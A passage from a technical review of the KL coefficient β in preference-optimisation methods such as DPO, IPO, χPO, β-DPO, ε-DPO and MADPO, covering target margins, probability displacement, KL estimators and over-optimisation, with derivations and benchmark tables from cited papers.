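With the usual single label per pair, the observed preference rate is 100% and the target margin is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO's optimum then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The problem also arises when people disagree, because a small number of labels can still be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer $y_w$, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time.

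One test used three possible responses and one label for each pair, and the labels gave a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always choosing the top-ranked response at every β tested.

Early stopping then limits the margin in place of the prior. In the one-pair calculation, the margin after many steps is roughly ln(β²t)/β, which is also the target margin for labels that favour $y_w$ by β²t to 1. At β = 0.5, stopping after 1,000 steps is therefore like training on labels split 250 to 1, and stopping after 4,000 steps is like training on labels split 1,000 to 1. The developer sets this ratio by choosing the training length, and nothing in the data supports one value over another.

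Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps rewards finite even when labels are unanimous, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

Their own remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It keeps the KL penalty but takes as its reward the probability that people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This reward can't exceed 1, whereas the log-odds in DPO have no limit. The loss on a pair becomes

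$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Under IPO, a single label has a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO's optimum gives the first a probability of 99% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 52% at β = 5. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three values.

IPO's optimum is still a posterior, although the evidence for a response now depends on which alternatives the annotators compared it with. The speed problem also has an easy fix, which is to multiply the loss by β. This leaves the target unchanged and makes the initial push the same for every pair, so a pair with a higher β stays closer to the reference throughout training.

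### Responses outside the data

A finite target controls only the responses in the dataset. In another example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reference gives three responses equal probability and annotators compare only the first two. Every policy with the target ratio between those two is optimal. With a target margin of 1 nat, the loss would be the same whether the model left the third response at 33% or raised it to 98%, but the KL divergence from the reference would be 0.07 nats in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

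Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, then at that objective's optimum every response in the dataset has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This fits the common observation, called probability displacement, that preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during training. The margin between them can still grow because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

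Their fix, SquaredPO, in effect gives each response its own coefficient, equal to β divided by π/π_ref. The coefficient rises as a response's probability falls, which counteracts displacement. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. SquaredPO's optimum isn't a posterior, for the reason given earlier about response-level coefficients.

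The network determines where the lost probability goes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear model in which the score of one response is always midway between the scores of two others. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and the data show only that the middle one beats one of the others. A margin of 2 nats between those two raises the third response from 33% to 87%, while the middle one falls to 12% and the one it beat falls to 2%. This shift is useful if the third response really is the best and harmful otherwise, and β doesn't directly control it. Changes can spread in the same way to other prompts, including ones where the developer chose a high β.

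Song and colleagues also prove that a DPO model can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference even when its implied rewards are almost right on the responses that the reference produces. If those implied rewards are all 0.05 too low and β = 0.1, the probability of each of those responses is e^(−0.5) = 0.61 times what it should be, and the remaining 39% can go to responses that the reference never produces. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be very large. Online RLHF doesn't have this problem, because it applies the KL penalty to the responses that the model produces during training. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of its optimum from the reference is at most 2R/β.

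Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the model's own responses, which need no labels. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
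| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

In HyPO, β still sets the target margin, and a separate weight λ controls the measured KL. To keep the model near the reference on particular prompts, a developer could raise λ on those prompts, which would be more direct than raising β.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak even at its exact optimum. With rewards between 0 and R, the posterior can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference, or about 22,000 times for R = 1 and β = 0.1. If a rare response is mistakenly given a high reward, it can therefore come to dominate the policy's output.

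They add a χ² penalty, half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. Their reason is statistical: the χ² divergence limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses used to estimate the reward. A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. With both penalties, a response's probability can rise by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same example. The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. It also clips extreme values.

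In a small example comparing DPO with χPO, the reference model chooses a safe response 50% of the time and each of two rare responses 5% of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and all other responses, including the bad rare one, have a reward of 0. The data contain neither rare response, and the learner guesses their rewards the wrong way round. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum puts 94% probability on the bad rare response and earns an average reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. χPO puts 26% on the bad rare response and 72% on the safe one, and earns 0.36.

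In their experiment, they trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With β fixed at 0.05, DPO lost almost 18 points when training increased from one pass over the data to four. χPO was much more stable, though it also declined at the higher β. These results come from one small model and one task. The theoretical guarantee also assumes a bound on the implied reward differences between all responses, including responses absent from the data.

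χPO gives up the Bayesian reading to get this protection. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds, but for responses that become more likely, the probability grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. No fixed likelihood multiplied by the reference gives that result.

### Over-optimisation at a fixed β

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β for each. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At low β, most runs with the largest model did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model.

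*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for RLHF that predicts quality from the square root of the KL divergence. The formula also fitted these results well. Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so the similarity suggests that errors in their implied rewards do much the same damage as errors in a separate reward model.

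The same β produced very different distances from the reference. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, and IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO. When a strong penalty kept the KL divergence small, response length explained more of the change in probabilities, perhaps because a model that can change only a little learns the simplest pattern first. A high β can therefore preserve most of the reference's behaviour while still letting the model learn a crude bias from the labels.

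Fitting the preferences better didn't reliably help either. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a DPO model's implied rewards ranked pairs correctly and how good its summaries were. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A model ranks pairs correctly if it has made preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, but both can still lose probability to worse responses.

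Later work confirms that the effect of β depends on the method. In 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* compared several methods for reducing over-optimisation, using TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogue data. At β = 0.01, all the earlier methods except χPO still over-optimised, while the paper's new method, which reweights the training examples, kept the KL divergence low. At β = 0.1, the new method moved further from the reference model than the other methods and performed better.

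### KL estimators in reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning penalises the model's own responses, but the effect of β depends on how the training program computes the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For a sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. Then

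$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average, but k₃ is popular because it varies less from sample to sample. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, and these choices give different gradients.

The table uses the question about the sky again, with single-token responses, after training has raised the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.9. It shows how strongly each choice pushes the log-odds of A back towards the reference when β = 1. It also shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models on mathematics problems.

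| Estimator and position | Push towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ in the reward | 0.16 | Stable |
| K₁ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K₃ in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |
| K₃ in the reward | −0.14 | Collapsed |

Only K₁ in the reward gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL. The gradient of K₁ in the loss averages to zero, so β adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference. K₃ in the reward pushes the model in the wrong direction. A has become too likely, but K₃ penalizes B by 1.61 and A by only 0.07, so training makes B even rarer. Raising β would then drive the model away from the reference faster.

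Putting K₃ in the loss, as GRPO usually does, produces the gradient of the forward KL at each token. This changes the optimum as well as the speed of training. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and β = 0.1, A has a probability of 96% at the optimum, compared with more than 99.99% in the posterior. β still controls the distance from the reference, but 1/β is no longer the number of times the evidence counts.

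The correct gradient also gave better results. At β = 0.05, using K₁ in the reward instead of K₃ in the loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Scores were generally higher at lower values of β, so the experiments don't show that staying close to the reference helped in itself.

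In large training runs, the model often learns from responses that a slightly older copy of it produced. When it does, none of the four choices has an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues still found that both of the stable choices prevented instability that appeared without a KL penalty. In that setting, β partly serves to stabilise the optimisation, regardless of the quality of the reference.

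GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards can also unintentionally vary the effective coefficient between prompts. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation s is equivalent to using a coefficient of βs with the original rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards, s is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original reward, on very easy and very hard prompts.

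### Prior strength or learning rate

In online reinforcement learning, β(x) can be read as the strength of the prior if it depends only on the prompt, training uses the gradient of the reverse KL for the whole response, and training comes close to its optimum. Any rescaling of rewards must be counted as part of β(x).

DPO also needs labels with enough disagreement to give a finite target, and data that covers the responses the model might come to produce. The network must also be able to represent the rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO may miss the KL-regularised optimum when the network can't, and proposes a modified loss, AuxDPO. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network won't help if the preferences themselves fail the cycle condition.

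A short DPO run with one label per pair meets few of these conditions. While βΔ is small, each pair's gradient is scaled by about β/2, so doubling β(x) has almost the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that example. The coefficient then controls how quickly the model learns from the label, and a high value moves the model further from the reference.

Two control experiments can separate these effects. The first divides each pair's loss by its β(x), which keeps the targets but gives every pair the same initial push. In the one-pair calculation, the margins after 20 steps become 4.4 nats at β = 0.5 and 7.9 at β = 0.1, which is the order the prior reading predicts. The second control uses one β₀ inside the sigmoid for all pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by β(x)/β₀. This keeps the initial differences in speed but removes the differences in target. If a method's advantage remains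 under the second control and disappears under the first, its per-example coefficients were acting as learning rates.

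## Methods that set the coefficient for each example

β-DPO, ε-DPO and MADPO share a starting idea, which is that some preference pairs teach a model more than others and should therefore get a different β. They use different signals to recognise such pairs. β-DPO and ε-DPO also change β in opposite directions, yet both beat ordinary DPO in most of their own tests.

### β-DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, compared two kinds of preference pair. The small-gap pairs came unchanged from Anthropic HH, where the two responses are often about equally good. For the large-gap pairs, they kept the preferred response and replaced the rejected one with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which was usually much worse. They trained Pythia models for one pass through each dataset, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data. On small-gap pairs,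 raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. On large-gap pairs, a higher β tended to help. They argue that close pairs are informative, so the model should update more on them, while obvious pairs provide little information and make overfitting more likely.

Replacing the rejected responses changed more than the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The new ones came from a fine-tuned model of the same family as the reference, so training on them makes the kind of text the reference tends to write less likely, and a low β lets this continue for longer. Each run also used a single β, so the experiment shows only that the best β differs between datasets, not that pairs within one run should have different values.

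The rule itself needs no extra model. It measures the gap by the reward difference that the model in training implies, $M_i=\beta_0\Delta_i$, and sets

$$\beta_i=\big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

Here β₀ is the base coefficient, usually 0.1, M₀ is a running average of M over recent batches, and α controls how strongly β responds to the difference between M and M₀. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1, a pair whose margin Δ is 30 nats has M = 3, so its coefficient doubles to 0.2. A pair with Δ = −20 nats has M = −2, which is 3 below the average, so its coefficient is (1 − 1.5) × 0.1 = −0.05.

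With a negative β, the DPO loss falls as Δ falls, so training moves the model further toward the rejected response. β is negative for every pair whose M is more than 1/α below the average. In Wu and colleagues' tests, performance usually peaked with α between 0.6 and 1.0. In that range, β becomes negative once M is more than 1 to 1.7 below the average, depending on α.

They did try the rule on individual pairs, but it did worse than ordinary DPO. The table gives win rates on Anthropic HH for two mixtures of small-gap and large-gap pairs:

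| Share of large-gap pairs | DPO | β set for each pair | β set for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Setting β for each pair also widened the distribution of M. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which receive extreme coefficients and then disproportionate updates. The widening is what one would expect if a higher β mostly sped up learning on pairs that were already ahead. If a higher β had mainly brought the target closer to the reference, it would have held back the pairs with large margins and narrowed the distribution. Negative coefficients would also widen it.

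This feedback between M and β can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimPO, which has no reference model, and calculated the gap with a separate reward model whose scores don't change during training. With one such reward model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.7% for plain SimPO, 49.1% with a coefficient for each pair and 54.9% with one for each batch.

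The published method therefore replaces $M_i$ with its average over the batch, and every pair in the batch shares the resulting β. This makes β-DPO much like DPO with a single β. Suppose M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs. The average over a random batch of 64 then has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so with α = 0.5 a typical batch changes β by about 12%. If M were normally distributed, the per-pair rule would give one pair in six a negative β, but with batch averaging this would practically never happen. The remaining variation depends largely on which pairs were sampled into the same batch, so it can't represent trust in the reference on a particular prompt.

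β-DPO also filters the data. It keeps 80% of each batch, choosing pairs at random but favouring those with M close to the average. The win rates below, on Anthropic HH, separate the two parts:

| Model | DPO | Batch-level β only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.2% | 27.2% | 30.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.8% | 43.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

Changing β alone added less than a point at 1.4B and almost four points at 2.8B. On AlpacaEval 2, the complete method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, though Mistral's unadjusted win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

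### ε-DPO

*ε-DPO*, the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, asks a different question about each pair: would a model trained with a slightly different β separate the two responses better? Training those other models would be far too expensive, but the formula for the posterior offers a shortcut. At coefficient β, the optimum shifts a response's log-probability by r/β, up to a constant. At β/λ it shifts it by λr/β, which is λ times as far. So

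$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}$$

The method applies this one token at a time. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Adding λ times the current model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference's logits gives an estimate of the model at β/λ. Setting λ to 1 + ε moves the mixture slightly past the current model, away from the reference, which approximates a lower β, while setting it to 1 − ε moves the mixture slightly back toward the reference, which approximates a higher β. DPO already runs both models on every pair, so the estimate requires no further passes.

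The monotonicity test then compares the log-odds of the preferred response under the three models. If they fall steadily as β rises, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If they rise steadily, it gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise the pair keeps β. The average coefficient over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

In the question about the sky, training had raised the probability of response A from 0.6 to 0.9, so its log-odds are 2.197 and Δ is 1.79. With ε = 0.01, the estimated log-odds are 2.215 at the lower β and 2.179 at the higher one. If A is the preferred response, the lower β separates the pair better, so β falls from 0.01 to 0.0099. If B is preferred, the signs reverse and β rises to 0.0101.

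For single-token responses like these, the test only checks whether Δ is positive. For longer ones, differentiating the mixed log-odds with respect to λ shows what it adds. At λ = 1 the slope is

$$\Delta-(K_w-K_l)$$

where $K_w$ is the sum, over the positions in the preferred response, of the KL divergence between the current model's next-token distribution and the reference's, and $K_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. For small ε, the method lowers β when this slope is positive and raises it when it is negative. A pair with a small or negative margin is therefore more likely to get a higher β. So is a pair with a long preferred response and a short rejected one, since each further token adds to K. In one example from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, the preferred response gives several suggestions for sore gums, while the rejected one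 promises advice and stops. The model already favoured the first by a wide margin, but ε-DPO still raised β, perhaps because of the lengths.

The benchmark tests used responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a separate reward model. The researchers tried four learning rates and three values of ε for their own method, and copied the other methods' scores from earlier reports. TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, has one version that replaces it at intervals and another that blends in the current model. All figures are win rates in per cent:

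| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 32.1 | **34.8** | **21.0** |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ε-DPO | **35.6** | 29.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
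| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TR-DPO (replacing) | 42.8 | **47.2** | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TR-DPO (blending) | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO | **46.4** | 44.9 | **36.7** |

ε-DPO beats DPO in every column. SimPO does better on two of the three Mistral measures, and both versions of TR-DPO have higher unadjusted win rates on Llama.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how far each method had to move the model from the reference to improve it. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic HH with β between 0.01 and 0.5 and plotted win rate against KL divergence. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO moved the model further from the original reference than either method and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

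Differences between pairs probably did not produce these gains. With ε = 0.01, the value chosen for both benchmark models, the highest and lowest coefficients in a batch differ by only 2%. The shared β can change much more, because each batch's average carries over to the next. If 70% of pairs lower β and 30% raise it, the shared β falls by 0.4% per step, which compounds to 32% after 100 steps and 79% after 400. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for a single β. Training a model with the shared β values recorded from an ε-DPO run, using the same value for every pair in a batch, would show how much the 2% difference matters.

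### MADPO

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, leaves β alone and changes the weight of each pair's loss. The first step is to train an ordinary reward model on the preference data. Let h be the reward it gives the preferred response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. A coefficient c then depends on the size of h:

$$c=c_{\min}+\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}$$

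It is close to c_max for small reward differences, equals 1 at the threshold τ, and approaches c_min for large ones, with λ setting how abruptly it changes. The loss on the pair is

$$-w\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}\;\text{ if }h>-\tau,\qquad w=1\;\text{ otherwise}$$

An ordinary weight in front of the logarithm leaves the target margin where it was. MADPO's weight changes the target because it depends on which response won. Suppose many annotators compare two responses, and the reward model is right that the first is better by h. A share σ(h) of the labels favours the first response and gets the weight σ(ch)/σ(h). The remaining share, σ(−h), gets σ(−ch)/σ(−h) as long as h is below τ. The total weights on the two sides are then σ(ch) and σ(−ch), just as if annotators had split in those proportions, and the loss is lowest at

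$$\beta\Delta=c\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Delta=\frac{h}{\beta/c}$$

A pair below the threshold therefore has the same target as in ordinary DPO with the coefficient β/c. With c_max = 4, c_min = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 7, a reward difference of 1 gives c = 3.97. Labels that favor the better response get a weight of 1.34, and labels that favor the worse one get 0.07. At β = 0.1, the target margin rises from 10 nats to about 40, which is the target ordinary DPO would have with β at about 0.025.

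Above the threshold the calculation changes, because labels against the better response now have h below −τ and keep a weight of 1. The two sides no longer balance in the same way, and the minimum moves to

$$\beta\Delta=h+\log w$$

Since w is at least one half here, damping lowers βΔ by at most ln 2, or 0.69. For a reward difference of 9, c is 0.17 and w is 0.83. The formula c·h would give a target margin of 16 nats, but the actual target is 88, compared with 90 for ordinary DPO. Rho states the c·h result for all pairs, although the proof of the next proposition uses the correct condition for large differences and shows only that a smaller c lowers the target. The claim that MADPO treats easy pairs as a high β would is therefore much too strong. Its effect on those pairs is close to that of an ordinary loss weight between one half and one.

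The targets can also conflict. Suppose three responses to a prompt are spaced 5 apart in reward. With the same settings, each adjacent pair requires βΔ = 14.2, while the outer pair, with a difference of 10, requires 9.6. No policy can fit all three pairs, so MADPO generally has no posterior when a prompt has several compared responses.

With a single label per pair, the weights mostly filter labels. A label that contradicts the reward model by 3 has its loss multiplied by about 0.0002, so training practically ignores it. Yet a label that contradicts the reward model by 8 keeps its full weight, even though it is more likely to be a mistake if the reward model is reasonably accurate. Rho added this exception for stability, because without it the weight grows without limit as h becomes more negative. In a stress test that reversed 30% of the labels, chosen from pairs with large reward differences,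 the uncapped version's gradients spiked by orders of magnitude, while the capped version's stayed close to DPO's. However, stable gradients don't prevent the model from learning the reversed labels.

For the main experiment, Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of TL;DR summaries. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained models' summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, with each pair shown in both orders. MADPO led IPO by 65 to 68 points in net win rate (wins minus losses), DPO by 31 to 35 and β-DPO by 2 to 11, depending on the sampling temperature.

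Rho criticises β-DPO because its batch-level β can become negative, but writes the β-DPO rule with Δ where Wu and colleagues use β₀Δ. At β₀ = 0.1, this change makes every deviation from the average ten times as large and a negative β far more likely. If Rho's experiments used this version for the comparison, they tested a less stable method than the original β-DPO.

The ablation results match the calculation above. Against the untrained Qwen model, DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45%. The version that only damps large reward differences had 48% to 52%, and the version that only amplifies small ones had 80% to 83%. The full method beat the amplification-only version by 5 points under greedy decoding, and the two were about equal at higher temperatures. Raising c_max from 2 to 6 increased the net win rate from 39% to 59%.

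A larger c_max acts like a lower β on most pairs, but the search for DPO's β included 0.01, which makes it less likely that DPO simply needed a lower β. Label filtering could still explain the results. Removing every pair on which the reward model disagrees with the label, and then running ordinary DPO, would test this. The results also come from one model family and one task, as Rho acknowledges.

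### Comparisons from 2026

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest later comparison in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. Their β-DPO and ε-DPO scores for instruction-tuned models match the original reports to the first decimal, so they add little independent evidence. β-DPO also looks worse than DPO on Mistral in their comparison, at 23.6% against 26.8%, because their DPO score matches a different report with a stronger baseline.

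The scores for models that start from base versions of Mistral and Llama are new. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Llama-3-8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| β-DPO | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| ε-DPO | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 25.2% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 25.2% |

ε-DPO's advantage over DPO holds up, at about 7 to 8 points. β-DPO's advantage is large on one model and nearly absent on the other. But SimPER, which has no β to tune, does about as well as ε-DPO. So does RMiPO, which Liao and colleagues propose. RMiPO has no reference model and keeps β the same for every pair. It varies the margin by which the preferred response must win, and demands more when the prompt does little to tell the two responses apart.

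Liao and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that β only rescales gradients and doesn't move the optimum. That is wrong when annotators disagree, because the target margin is then inversely proportional to β. Still, their results show that a method can adapt to each pair and match ε-DPO without a reference model. The differences were small on six tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 23.5 with DPO, 23.8 with β-DPO, 24.6 with ε-DPO and 24.9 with RMiPO.

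### Opposite rules with the same aim

Wu and colleagues lower β on pairs with small margins so that the model will learn more from them. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method instead raises β on pairs whose average margin is smaller, for the same reason. Wu and colleagues' argument is about the target, which moves further from the reference as β falls, while the other paper's is about the gradient, which grows with β at small margins.

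The gradient argument holds only while βΔ is below 1.28, an implied preference probability of 78%. Above that, a higher β shrinks the gradient on a pair. The table applies each rule to three pairs, with a starting β of 0.1. The β-DPO column uses the per-pair rule with α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1. The ε-DPO column changes β by a factor of two instead of the method's 1%, and is based on the assumption that response lengths don't affect the test.

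| Margin so far | Push with β = 0.1 | β-DPO's direction | ε-DPO's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 nats | 0.062 | 0.013 (β = 0.025) | 0.146 (β = 0.2) |
| 10 nats | 0.027 | 0.027 (β = 0.1) | 0.019 (β = 0.05) |
| 30 nats | 0.0047 | 0.0005 (β = 0.2) | 0.0091 (β = 0.05) |

On the confusing pair, β-DPO's rule sets a more distant target but cuts the push by almost four-fifths, so in a short run the model may never get near that target. ε-DPO's direction more than doubles the push and brings the target closer. On the easiest pair, β-DPO's rule nearly stops training, as intended, while ε-DPO's direction keeps the model learning from a pair it has already learned.

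Experiments by Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, show that the gradient can dominate in a real language model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with plain gradient descent, ended 0.83 nats per token from the reference at β = 0.002. A higher β of 0.01 kept it closer, at 0.54 nats, as the usual account predicts. But at still lower values of β the model barely moved. Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that learning on a pair effectively stops when its push falls below some tolerance t. The final margin is then

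$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\Big)$$

for β above 2t, and zero below it. It peaks at β ≈ 4.6t, where βΔ is again 1.28.

This may also explain why Wu and colleagues' first experiment didn't carry over to individual pairs. In that experiment β differed only between runs, so Adam largely cancelled its effect on gradient size but not its effect on the target, and a lower β helped on small-gap pairs. When β varies within a batch, the effect on gradient size remains. Lowering β on the hard pairs then reduced their share of each update, and performance fell. Kruzhilov divides the loss by β to remove the effect on gradient size, but tested this only with one β per run. Dividing each pair's loss by its own $\beta_i$ would show whether β-DPO's original rule can work.

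The difference between target and gradient thus explains the opposing arguments but not the reported gains. The successful version of β-DPO gives every pair in a batch the same β, and ε-DPO's coefficients within a batch differ by 2%, so neither result is much evidence about which pairs should have the higher β. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a method for training a Chinese-language safety filter, is more direct evidence for β-DPO's direction. It multiplies each pair's β by a factor that is larger when the model already separates the responses well, and reports gains over DPO.

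MADPO avoids the conflict on small reward differences because its weights raise both the target and the push, which no change in β alone could do. For a reward difference of 1 at the start of training, the target quadruples and the average push over many labels rises from 0.023 to 0.048.

### What the rules imply about trust

β-DPO's per-pair rule is odd if β expresses trust in the reference model. The rule raises β with M, which is large when training has moved the model far from the reference in favour of the preferred response, so it would place the most trust in the reference where the model has departed from it furthest. The rule makes more sense if β reflects label noise, since annotators are probably more consistent on obvious pairs, and consistent labels call for a high β in the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues instead regard large-gap pairs as low-quality data and raise β to protect the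 model from them.

ε-DPO has a more natural interpretation in terms of trust. Apart from the effect of length, it raises β when Δ is negative, which means that the reference favours the preferred response more strongly than the current model does. The reference gains influence where it agrees better with the label, and loses influence where the current model does. But the label decides every case, so the rule never protects something the reference has right from a label that has it wrong. In an example about the singer Bessie Smith, the preferred response only offers links to an encyclopedia, and the researchers themselves regard the label as close to reversed. The model had learned to favour that response by a very wide margin, and ε-DPO lowered β, which allows it to move further still.

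MADPO uses a reward model to set how much weight each label gets, and it gives the reference the same weight on every pair. β-DPO and ε-DPO, by contrast, compute β from the model being trained, so a pair's coefficient changes from step to step and doesn't correspond to a fixed posterior. MallowsPO avoids this by computing its coefficients before training. *SP^2DPO* (2026) takes its coefficients from language models' judgements of what each preference is about and how reliable it is, and averages them over several annotators. A coefficient based on reliability fits the noise reading only if more reliable labels get a higher β, but a developer who thinks of β as caution would naturally give them a lower one.

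## Changing the reference model instead of its weight

A per-example coefficient changes how much the evidence counts on a pair, but it leaves the reference's odds between the two responses alone. Other methods change those odds. To compare the approaches, let z be the log-odds of the preferred over the rejected response under the model in training, and let $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ be the same log-odds under the reference. The log-ratio margin Δ is the difference between them, so DPO's preference probability is

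$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(z-\gamma_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Changing β rescales the distance between z and $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$. Changing $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ moves the point from which training measures that distance.

### Offsets as edits to the prior

Some losses require the preferred response to win by a set amount m. Many papers call m a target margin, but "offset" avoids confusion with Δ. The loss subtracts it inside the sigmoid:

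$$\sigma(\beta\Delta-m)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[z-\Big(\gamma_{\text{ref}}+\frac{m}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

This is ordinary DPO with a reference that favours the preferred response by an extra m/β nats. At β = 0.1, an offset of m = 0.5 shifts the reference's log-odds by 5 nats, which multiplies its odds by 148. In the running example, where the reference gives response A a probability of 10%, a label in favour of A would train the model as if the reference had given A 94%.

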